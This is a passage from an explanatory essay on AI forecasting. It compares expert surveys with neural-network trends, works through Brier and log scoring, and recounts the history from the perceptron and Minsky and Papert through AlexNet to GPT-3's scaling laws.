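# How forecasters should weigh expert consensus against the track record of neural-network approaches

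## The question, and how forecasts are scored

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) work with two kinds of evidence that often disagree. One is expert consensus, usually the median answer in a survey of researchers in the field. The other is the progress of neural networks, the learning programs that have dominated AI since 2012, together with the record of the people who believed in them early. For decades many AI researchers wrongly judged neural networks a dead end. Some forecasters conclude that the recent progress of neural networks should count for more than expert surveys. Others answer that the proponents made bad forecasts too, and that their successes look impressive because admirers picked them out afterwards.

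A 2026 survey shows the conflict on a small scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers, collected in April and May, on when an AI model will first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 8 hours or more. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, whom researchers select for high measured accuracy on earlier questions, mostly in geopolitics. The public answered 2037.

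The trend points to an earlier date. METR, a research organisation that tests AI on long tasks, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs each AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 80%. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 197 days over the whole series and 131 days since 2023. Those estimates are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds the 80% trend very similar. Counting from the survey's opening, the faster rate gives March 2027 and the slower one August 2027, about three years before the median expert's date. On 8 May, while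 the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Counting from that result instead makes both dates four to six months earlier, though one measurement above the trend is weak grounds for revising it.

For larger milestones, the same gap spans more years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare that date with prediction markets and models based on computing power, whose central estimates fall in the 2030s. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since a market needs a target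 that someone can check, and such targets tend to be easier to meet. But Sarma and colleagues also report that people who use the same definition and data still disagree substantially.

Anyone planning around the dates forecast by the panel and the trend line must combine them somehow. Taking the midpoint means trusting both equally, which is itself a judgement about their past accuracy.

### Neural networks, and three claims about their critics

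A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on the result. A training procedure feeds in examples, measures the error and slightly adjusts the connection strengths, repeating this until the error is small. To write a spam filter by hand, a programmer has to think of rules, such as flagging any message from an unknown sender that mentions a prize. With a neural network, the programmer instead supplies thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and training finds connection strengths that separate spam from the rest. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally capable given enough computing power and data.

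The argument from the critics' failure runs together three claims:

- Experts were wrong about neural networks.
- Experts are poor forecasters of AI in general.
- Neural-network proponents are better forecasters than the experts.

Experts could have misjudged neural networks, which are one research programme, and still have forecast everything else in AI quite well. Also, many of the researchers who answer surveys today work with neural networks themselves, so an earlier generation's mistake about whether the approach would work is not obviously theirs.

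To show that experts forecast AI badly in general, we would have to score their forecasts on many questions, including unremarkable ones they got right and ones where progress came later than they predicted. Such scores exist for some recent surveys and contests, but not for the largest question, which is when general AI will arrive. As Sarma and colleagues point out, experts necessarily lack a track record on general AI, and so do their opponents.

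To show that proponents of neural networks forecast better than experts, we need scores for both groups. Experts may have forecast badly and proponents worse, or both may have done worse than a straight line extended through past data. The proponents' score must also cover their whole track record, meaning all their past forecasts, right and wrong, compared with what happened. Someone who looks back today at the few researchers who still believed in neural networks when the approach was out of favor has chosen them because they turned out to be right. Ideas that failed had committed backers too, and hardly anyone collects their forecasts now. This after-the-fact selection can produce a good record by chance alone. For example, if 64 people each call six coin tosses, on average one of them gets all six right.

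### Scoring rules and calibration

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no event, let *p* be the stated probability and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two over *n* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of *p* scores ln *p* if the event occurs and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. It is never above zero, and higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the two rules to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952.

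Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes, and by no other report. The algebra is short. Suppose she believes the chance is *q* and reports *x*. The Brier penalty she expects is

*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = (*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Her report does not affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *x* = *q*. With the log score she expects *q* ln *x* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *x*), which is also highest at *x* = *q*. Under either rule, she scores worse on average if she reports a probability more extreme or more cautious than the one she believes.

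Many natural-looking rules lack this property. One is the linear score, which gives forecasters the probability they assigned to the actual outcome and which *Forecasting* (2020) lists as improper. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.52 from reporting 60% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 0.60 from reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggerated confidence. Counting hits and misses has a different flaw. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that such a count cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold, so with a 50% threshold, forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same score. Public arguments over who "called" the rise of neural networks mostly rely on counting hits.

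The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalize confident errors. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which compares the two rules for events with a true chance of one in a thousand, recommends the Brier score only where overconfidence is less dangerous. The log score is useful in disputes about AI because it separates "unlikely" from "impossible", and one side has often called a result unlikely while the other side's critics have called it impossible. Its drawback is that a single 0% forecast for something that then happens scores minus infinity, and the forecaster's average stays there however good the later forecasts are.

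Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Crowds can be well calibrated on a large scale. *The knowability of the future* finds that, across about one million resolved prediction-market contracts in twelve domains, events occurred at close to the frequencies that market prices implied. This agreement is an average, though, and EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) mentions systematic over- and underestimates in some highly consequential areas.

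A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who says 80% on two mornings in seven and 10% on the others, and is also perfectly calibrated, gets a better (lower) score of 0.11. The Brier score rewards the ability to tell wet days from dry ones as well as calibration.

### A sceptic, an optimist and a baseline

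Suppose a sceptic about neural networks gives 10% to each of two events, and an optimist gives 70% to each. One event happens. The sceptic's penalties are (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for the event that happened and 0.1² = 0.01 for the other, a mean of 0.41. The optimist's are 0.09 and 0.49, a mean of 0.29, so the optimist does better. If neither event happens, the sceptic's mean penalty is 0.01 and the optimist's is 0.49.

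| Events that happen | Sceptic (10% each) | Optimist (70% each) | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Changing one outcome reverses the ranking. Over a long run of such questions, the optimist does better on the Brier score if more than 40% of the events happen, and the sceptic does better if fewer do. The break-even point on the log score is about 36%, because the log score penalizes the sceptic's confident misses more heavily. Between 36% and 40%, the two scores rank the forecasters differently.

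The right-hand column of the table is for a person who knows nothing and gives every event a 50% chance. In the case where one event happens, this person beats both the sceptic and the optimist, so the optimist's win over the sceptic doesn't show that the optimist had any skill. To judge skill, we need to compare forecasts with a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have made without expertise.

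The two standard baselines for a quantity that changes over time are no change and trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured trend continues at its past rate. For example, the panel's shorter-range question asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. No change gives 1.5 hours. Extending METR's long-run trend from the day the survey opened gives about 3.7 hours, and extending the faster trend since 2023 gives about 5.8. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Mythos measurement proved the no-change forecast wrong within three weeks, so that baseline is easy to beat and the trend lines are the harder test.

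Comparing a forecast with a baseline also shows what the forecast assumes. The median expert's 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 is close to the long-run trend. Reaching the median of 8 hours for 2030 would then take one doubling about every two and a half to three years, compared with one every four to seven months in METR's data. The two medians come from separate questions and need not describe any one person's view, but together they imply a sharp slowdown. That forecast may be right. Trend extrapolation assumes continuity, as Sarma and colleagues stress, so it cannot foresee a plateau or a breakthrough. An expert who departs from the trend and turns out right has shown skill that merely repeating the trend would not show.

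The skill score, a common summary, is the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on the baseline's. When one event happens, the optimist's skill relative to the 50% guesser is −16% and the sceptic's is −64%. *Forecasting* classes this measure as improper too, so it is a poor basis for prizes. Subtracting the baseline's score from the forecaster's avoids the problem, because the forecaster's reports cannot change the baseline's score.

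### Reference classes and base rates

When there is no trend to extend, the usual baseline is a frequency. For example, a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, and 5 of the firm's last 20 kitchens were ready on time. Those 20 jobs are the reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar. The base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, is 25%, a sensible starting point before anyone looks at the plans. But this house is a century old, and only 1 of the 8 kitchens the firm fitted in old houses was ready on time, or 12.5%. The narrower class is more similar to this case but provides less evidence, and there is no formula for choosing between them.

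In AI, the choice of reference class can decide a forecast before anyone looks at the details. A sceptic and a proponent can both use base rates and still disagree about general AI, because the sceptic may group it with breakthroughs the field has promised in the past, while the proponent may group it with tasks that neural networks have mastered since 2012.

### Statements and questions that resist scoring

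Claims such as "Neural networks will never really understand language" and "this approach will change everything" can't be scored because they have no date, test or probability, and their authors can defend them indefinitely. Much of the older record on both sides consists of such remarks, and converting them into numbers afterwards gives the scorer a lot of influence over the result. If a critic called something unlikely and it happened, reading "unlikely" as 10% yields a Brier score of 0.81, while reading it as 30% yields 0.49.

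The Forecasting Research Institute tried to define even "artificial general intelligence" precisely enough to score forecasts about it. Its definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasters predict whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The panel's vote resolves the question even where the definition is vague, though imperfectly.

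A precise question about whether AI is progressing fast can also become hard to score, because fast progress makes existing tests less reliable. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

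### Many questions, one cause

Ten questions about AI amount to a single test of a forecaster if one cause determines all the answers. Suppose they ask whether AI will reach some level in mathematics, programming, translation and so on, and every answer depends on whether larger neural networks keep improving. A forecaster who misjudges that will miss all ten. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains the log score through the product of a forecaster's probabilities, which equals the probability of the whole set of outcomes only when the events are independent. Suppose a forecaster gave 5% to each of ten events, and all of them happened. If the events were independent, she gave that outcome about one chance in ten trillion, which suggests she is a bad forecaster. If they were so closely linked that either all or none would happen, she gave it one chance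 in twenty, and the miss could be bad luck.

Most real cases lie in between. If the errors on *n* questions have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, the questions carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* at 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under 2, so more questions on the same theme soon add little information.

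Forecasting researchers disagree about how much the recent record on AI should count against forecasters. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, within the year. Some of the experts the blog consulted did not find this record strange. They reasoned that 95% forecasts should fail one time in twenty, and that because AI abilities rise together, the misses from 2022 to 2026 may be one big correlated failure, after which forecasts would return to their ordinary accuracy. Others suspected that starting from a base rate and adjusting a little, which is usually the best method, works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling.

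The forecasters saw results each year and could correct their predictions, so repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to one unlucky draw. This makes the single-failure reading less convincing than it would be if they had made all their predictions at once. If the errors had a common cause that is still at work, forecasts for 2027 could be wrong in the same way.

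## The rejection of neural networks in 1969 and its reversal in 2012

The case people cite most often against expert judgement of neural networks begins with a machine from the late 1950s. By 1969 many AI researchers regarded its approach as a dead end, and neural networks did not beat rival methods at recognising objects in ordinary photographs until 2012. But the machine's supporters had also made some bad forecasts, years before the critics reached their verdict.

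### The perceptron and its publicity

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron, a neural network that learned to sort simple images. In July 1958 he and his funder, the US Office of Naval Research, presented the project to the press in Washington. The machine did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer. The simulation correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view in 97 of 100 trials. The fullest history of what followed is Mikel Olazaran's thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved.

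The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". On 13 July, the newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. It also reported Rosenblatt's predictions that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant translation of speech was only one more step away, though a difficult one.

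Rosenblatt later complained about the coverage and compared the reporters to happy bloodhounds. Marshall Yovits, the Navy official who funded him, told Olazaran that a government agency has to publicise its projects to keep public support. But Rosenblatt was also partly to blame, because he wrote in a 1959 paper that the perceptron was "capable of having original ideas". In fact, it only compared images by how far they overlapped on its grid of light sensors, so it could tell left from right but couldn't recognise a square as a square. If the demonstration had used triangles and squares of similar size in random positions, the perceptron could not have told them apart.

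Most of these predictions had no date, so nobody can score them properly. "One more step" does suggest that speech translation was close, and on that reading Rosenblatt was wrong by about half a century. (The critics had similar trouble with reporters. In 1970 Life magazine quoted one of them, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it.)

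### What a single layer can and cannot compute

The finished machine, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and 8 response units. Fixed connections, wired mostly at random, linked the sensors to the association units, and adjustable connections linked the association units to the response units. Researchers call this a single-layer network because only one layer of connections changes during training.

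Each response unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise. With *v* for an incoming signal and *w* for the strength, or weight, of its connection:

output = 1 if Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ ≥ *θ*, otherwise 0

To train it, the operator shows the machine an example and compares its output *o* with the target *t*. Each weight then changes by *η*(*t* − *o*)*v*, where *η* is a small step size. If the output is right, nothing changes. If it is 0 and should have been 1, the active connections get stronger, and if it is 1 and should have been 0, they get weaker. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the weights solves the task, this procedure finds one after a finite number of corrections. This guarantee was remarkable for a machine that nobody had programmed, and it drew other researchers into the field.

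The guarantee is empty when no such setting exists. With two inputs, a single unit can easily compute "and", which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 will do. It cannot compute "exclusive-or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Call the two weights *a* and *b*:

| First input | Second input | Required output | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
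| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < *θ* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* ≥ *θ* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* ≥ *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* < *θ* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* ≥ 2*θ*. Since *θ* is positive, 2*θ* is larger than *θ*, so the condition in the last row cannot hold. More training doesn't help, because no values of *a*, *b* and *θ* satisfy all the conditions.

An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. The output fires when one input is on, because the sum is 1, but not when both are on, because the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Neural-network researchers knew this in the early 1960s, but they had no way to train such a network. Rosenblatt's rule requires a target for every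 unit it adjusts, and no one knew what the target for a hidden unit should be.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on symbolic AI, in which a programmer writes rules for manipulating symbols. They began a mathematical study of the perceptron's limits in about 1963 and published it in 1969 as a book, *Perceptrons*.

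Exclusive-or alone would have been a weak objection, because in Rosenblatt's machine a single association unit wired to both inputs can serve as the hidden unit. Minsky and Papert asked how this remedy scales. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of image points that any one association unit is connected to. They argued that the design is interesting only if the order stays small as the image grows, because otherwise the machine is no longer combining simple local observations.

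Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity, meaning whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even, only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. Exclusive-or is parity with two points. The Mark 1 had 400 sensors and allowed each association unit at most 40 connections, so it could not compute parity across all of them.

Another of their results concerns connectedness, which asks whether all the active points form a single figure. Here too the necessary order grows without limit. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units would have to see many hundreds of points each. Minsky and Papert also gave a simple proof for perceptrons whose association units each see only a small patch. Take a long figure that can change at its left end, its right end or both, and draw it so that it is disconnected at first, connected after either change alone,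 and disconnected again after both. If the figure is long enough, no unit sees both ends, so the two changes affect the total signal separately. Write *S*₀₀ for the total with no change, *S*₁₀ and *S*₀₁ for the totals with one change, and *S*₁₁ for the total with both. Then

*S*₁₁ = *S*₁₀ + *S*₀₁ − *S*₀₀

As in the exclusive-or table, the first two terms must each reach the threshold and *S*₀₀ must fall below it. *S*₁₁ is therefore above the threshold, so the machine wrongly classifies a broken figure as connected.

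Minsky and Papert made effective use of the fact that ordinary computer programs solve both problems easily. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He argued that failing at parity is hardly a defect in a model of human perception. His reply partly answers the parity result, but it was little help to anyone who wanted a useful machine.

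The book's theorems are correct, but they cover only one kind of machine, not the much larger class of networks with several layers of adjustable connections. For that class, Minsky and Papert offered "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and invited others to confirm or reject it. They gave no date or probability for this guess, and they allowed that someone might find a powerful learning theorem for such networks. According to Olazaran, much of the field nonetheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing.

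### Did the book end the funding?

According to the dates in Olazaran's thesis, two of the three main American neural-network groups had left the field before *Perceptrons* appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved to signal processing, where the same learning methods worked well on antennas and telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute lost the funding for its neural-network machine in 1966 and turned to building a robot with symbolic methods. These dates do not fit well with the usual story that *Perceptrons* killed neural-network research by cutting off its money. Papert was also sceptical of that story, and complained of being given a role in a romantic tale with "fairytale resonances" (Papert, 1988).

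Rosenblatt kept working with less and less money. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was failing to attract larger sums well before the book came out. Denicoff's office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions, but ARPA backed symbolic AI. American science funding also grew much more slowly from about 1965, and a provision in the 1970 defence budget, the Mansfield Amendment, required military research to have a direct military use. Richard O'Brien, the head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, blamed the amendment for the loss of grants that he put at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That is far more than Denicoff's figures suggest, so at least one of the two men probably misremembered. Neither blamed the book for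 Rosenblatt's funding problems. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971.

Much of the critics' influence came before the 1969 book and in person. Minsky had argued against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s. In a 1961 article he wrote that randomly wired perceptrons could probably never recognise a figure made of two separate parts. He also consulted for the Stanford Research Institute, which hired one of his students as it changed direction. Charles Rosen, a member of the group there, remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Minsky and Papert both said later that they had wanted to stop money from going to a programme they considered misguided. In 1981 Minsky told The New Yorker that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book put a stop to them.

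Olazaran concludes that the book gave a final push to a decline already under way, and the chronology supports this. It is harder to accept his claim, in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), that the official reading of the debate came from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority. In his thesis he also finds nothing compelling in the case against neural networks as a whole. The thesis starts from a school of sociology that holds that technical superiority can never explain how a controversy ends, since the ending decides which side counts as superior. A reader who rejects that premise can still use the dates and the interviews, though the interviews took place some twenty years after the events. Some of the perceptron's difficulties would have remained whoever had won the argument.

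### How reasonable was the verdict?

One difficulty was size. The Mark 1 stored each adjustable weight in a small motor-driven device, and its 512 weights filled a room. The network that won in 2012 had 60 million weights, more than 100,000 times as many. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reproduces Minsky's recollection that he considered big random networks early on but gave up on them because they were either a bad idea or would need "thousands or millions of neurons", which he could not afford. His estimate of the number of neurons needed turned out to be roughly right.

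Training was the other difficulty, as Rosenblatt admitted. His 1962 book lists fifteen open problems, including the lack of an efficient way to train a network's earlier layers. He also called the separation of a figure from its background one of the "most baffling impediments" to progress, seven years before Minsky and Papert published their theorem on connectedness. Widrow told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert's book had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it useless, and that his own group was by then working on far more sophisticated networks. His criticism of the book's scope was fair, but his group had no good method for training those networks either, and it had left the field.

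A research manager who refused to pay for a giant perceptron in 1969 was probably right. Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt and liked the work, said that a large machine would have been pointless at the time. The weak part of the critics' case was their inference from "no one can train these networks now" to "the extension is sterile", which the mathematics did not support.

The essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, describes an "epistemic trap". A very general learning method performs worst when computers are slow and data are scarce, because rivals can build in human knowledge and win. The general method then attracts little money and few researchers, which makes it look even worse. On this account, neural networks could not have succeeded decades earlier under any circumstances. This is speculative and may be too fatalistic, since more researchers might have found the training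 methods sooner. More persuasively, gwern argues that before about 2010, supporters of neural networks had almost no way to show that the approach would improve with scale, because nobody could run large enough experiments. gwern is usually willing to trust trend graphs, but could not recall any graph of neural network performance that a forecaster should have believed.

### Backpropagation, and a second loss of interest

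In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known a way to train hidden units, called backpropagation. Others had found the method before them, and Paul Werbos had described it in 1974. It replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve *f*, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the network's error. The training program computes an error signal *δ* for each output unit and passes these signals backwards through the connections. The signal for a hidden unit *j* is

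*δ*ⱼ = *f*′(*s*ⱼ) × Σ *w*ⱼₖ*δ*ₖ

Here *s*ⱼ is the unit's total input, *f*′ is the slope of the curve at that point, and the sum runs over every unit *k* that receives a signal from *j*. Each connection into the hidden unit then changes by *η* times *δ*ⱼ times the signal it carries, much as in Rosenblatt's rule. Nobody has to supply a target for the hidden unit. In the exclusive-or network above, suppose the output is too high when both inputs are on. The hidden unit's connection to the output has a weight of −2, so more activity in the hidden unit would have lowered the output, and the procedure therefore strengthens the connections leading into it.

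This showed that the extension to several layers was not sterile, but it was not the theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought possible. Backpropagation can settle on a poor solution even when a better one exists. People used it because it worked in practice, and for a long time it worked only on fairly small problems.

Liu estimates that neural networks in the mid-1980s had around 10,000 weights and four layers, and observes that the research community faded away again from about 1990 to 2010, this time without any famous book or public quarrel. This later decline is further evidence against blaming *Perceptrons* for the earlier one.

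Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built the winning network of 2012, write in a later prologue to their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, that backpropagation worked for a variety of tasks but fell short of its advocates' very high expectations. This was another case of over-promising by the proponents. Networks with many layers, which should have given the best results, were the hardest to train, and many researchers concluded that training them from random starting weights was too difficult. The three write that, with hindsight, these networks needed far more labelled data and vastly more computing power.

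Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, had met the same obstacle when he was a graduate student. In an interview that Liu reproduces, Norvig recalls that Hinton visited Berkeley in about 1981 and inspired a group of students to write a neural network from scratch. The network learned exclusive-or, but it ran for two days on its first real problem without solving it, and the students went back to symbolic methods. Norvig thinks a present-day computer would finish in about five seconds.

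Giving up was a sensible response to that experiment. The neglect of neural networks that read handwriting is harder to defend, because they worked and experts discounted the results out of dislike for how they were obtained. Norvig's interviewer remembers the AI researcher Daphne Koller saying in about 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks but were too ad hoc to deserve attention. Norvig had a similar reservation at the time, since the developers seemed to be tuning their system to individual images. He now says that its lead over other methods should have been taken as a sign.

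### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The evidence that changed minds came from a contest whose rules the critics accepted. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues, with the help of paid online workers, assembled ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs. Most earlier collections held tens of thousands. From 2010 the organisers held a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each entry had to name the object in each of 150,000 test photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, explains that each photograph had only one official label even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple, so the rules allowed five guesses per photograph and counted an error only if all five were wrong.

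The winners in 2010 and 2011 used features that people had designed by hand. Their programs measured local patterns of edges and texture, summarised them as a long list of numbers, and trained a fairly simple classifier on the list. According to the prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, most vision researchers assumed that a network which learned everything from labelled examples would never solve the task. A leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This is the 2012 winners' description of their opponents and may be a little unkind, but it is consistent with the methods that won the first two contests.

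Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, entered the 2012 contest with the network now known as AlexNet. It had eight layers of adjustable connections and 650,000 units. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This let the network recognise a pattern on the right of an image after learning it on the left, which Rosenblatt's machine could not do. Training took five to six days on two video-game graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

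AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. AlexNet's result came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on additional ImageNet pictures. A single network without the extra pictures had an error rate of 18.2%, still far lower than that of the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers. AlexNet also won that year's other main task, which required programs to identify an object and mark its location.

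Progress before AlexNet had been much slower. On the 2010 test images, the best contest entry had an error rate of 28.2%. The best result published afterwards with hand-designed features was 25.7%, or 2.5 percentage points lower. AlexNet reduced the error rate by another 8.7 points, to 17.0%. A forecaster who extended the existing trend in 2011 would have missed this jump, because hardly anyone was entering neural networks and the trend gave no information about them.

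The experiments were also relevant to the old guess about multilayer networks. When the Toronto researchers removed any one of the middle layers, the network's error on its single best guess rose by about 2 percentage points, so its accuracy depended on its depth. In their paper, they also forecast that the results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics cards). By 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three. That counts in the proponents' favour, but the forecast had no date or number, and the later gains also needed more layers and many technical improvements.

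According to the epilogue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, vision researchers switched to deep neural networks over the next year or two, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu soon put such networks into wide use. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, long-standing proponents, likewise credit the result with the rapid adoption of deep learning in computer vision. The contest's organisers, who had less of a stake, were calling 2012 a turning point by 2014. Neural networks had overtaken the older hand-designed methods, though the organisers add that one family of these still performed strongly through 2014.

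### Scoring a judgement that took 43 years to fail

The critics of 1969 were right about the machines of their time but wrong about what the approach could become. How well they forecast depends on the deadline. Suppose a critic in 1969 had given neural networks a 5% chance of beating rival methods at recognising objects in photographs within 20 years, and the same chance within 50, while a supporter had given 60% for each. Because the networks succeeded in 2012, the critic's Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.0025 on the 20-year question and 0.90 on the 50-year question, and the supporter's would be 0.36 and 0.16. The critics' word "sterile" could mean "not in the next two decades", which was an excellent forecast, or "never", which was a terrible one.

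The experts of 2012 changed course within about two years of seeing a clear result on a test they trusted. They were good at judging finished work but poor at predicting what an approach would do with computers and data that did not exist yet. Experts answering a survey about the distant future have to make that kind of prediction.

A track record is of limited use on questions that take decades to settle. The 2012 result vindicated Rosenblatt's general idea 41 years after his death. A funder comparing the two camps' past accuracy in 1975 would have found inflated press claims about neural networks and a book of correct theorems by their critics, and would have backed the critics.

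## GPT-3 and the argument from the critics' record

By 2020 the same comparison favoured the other camp. That May, OpenAI announced GPT-3, then by far the largest neural network anyone had trained. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern used it to argue that AI experts who had spent years explaining why neural networks would fail should not expect to be believed when they say that powerful AI is far away.

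### What GPT-3 showed

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its predecessor GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many, but its design had hardly changed, and OpenAI trained it in much the same way on text from the internet. Yet it could do things GPT-2 mostly could not. If a user typed in a few examples of a task, such as unscrambling anagrams or translating into English, GPT-3 could often do the next one, although nobody had trained it for that task and its parameters did not change. Gwern calls this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

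The other evidence was a curve. Researchers at OpenAI had measured how a language model's prediction error, called the loss, falls as developers use more computing to train it. The loss is the log score with its sign reversed, averaged over all the pieces of text that the model has to predict. Gwern quotes this formula for models of GPT-3's type:

loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

Here *C* is the computing used in training, measured in days of work by a machine that does a thousand trillion operations per second. The formula is a power law, so every tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by the same proportion, about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computing would lower the loss to 1.24, and halving it from 1.73 would take about 1.9 million times as much.

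GPT-3 stayed on the curve that smaller models had established. Many people had expected the gains to run out before then, including Gwern, who thought the curves were already starting to bend. The essay overstates one gain. It reports that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter.

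### The argument, step by step

The part of the essay called "Critiquing The Critics" looks back over the decade before GPT-3. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the mid-2010s, respected experts kept predicting that neural networks would stall because of flaws that more computing could not fix.
2. They were wrong, and few of them said so or asked why.
3. A small group, whom the rest of the field dismissed as fanatics, expected what happened.
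4. So those experts' reassurances about AI carry little information.

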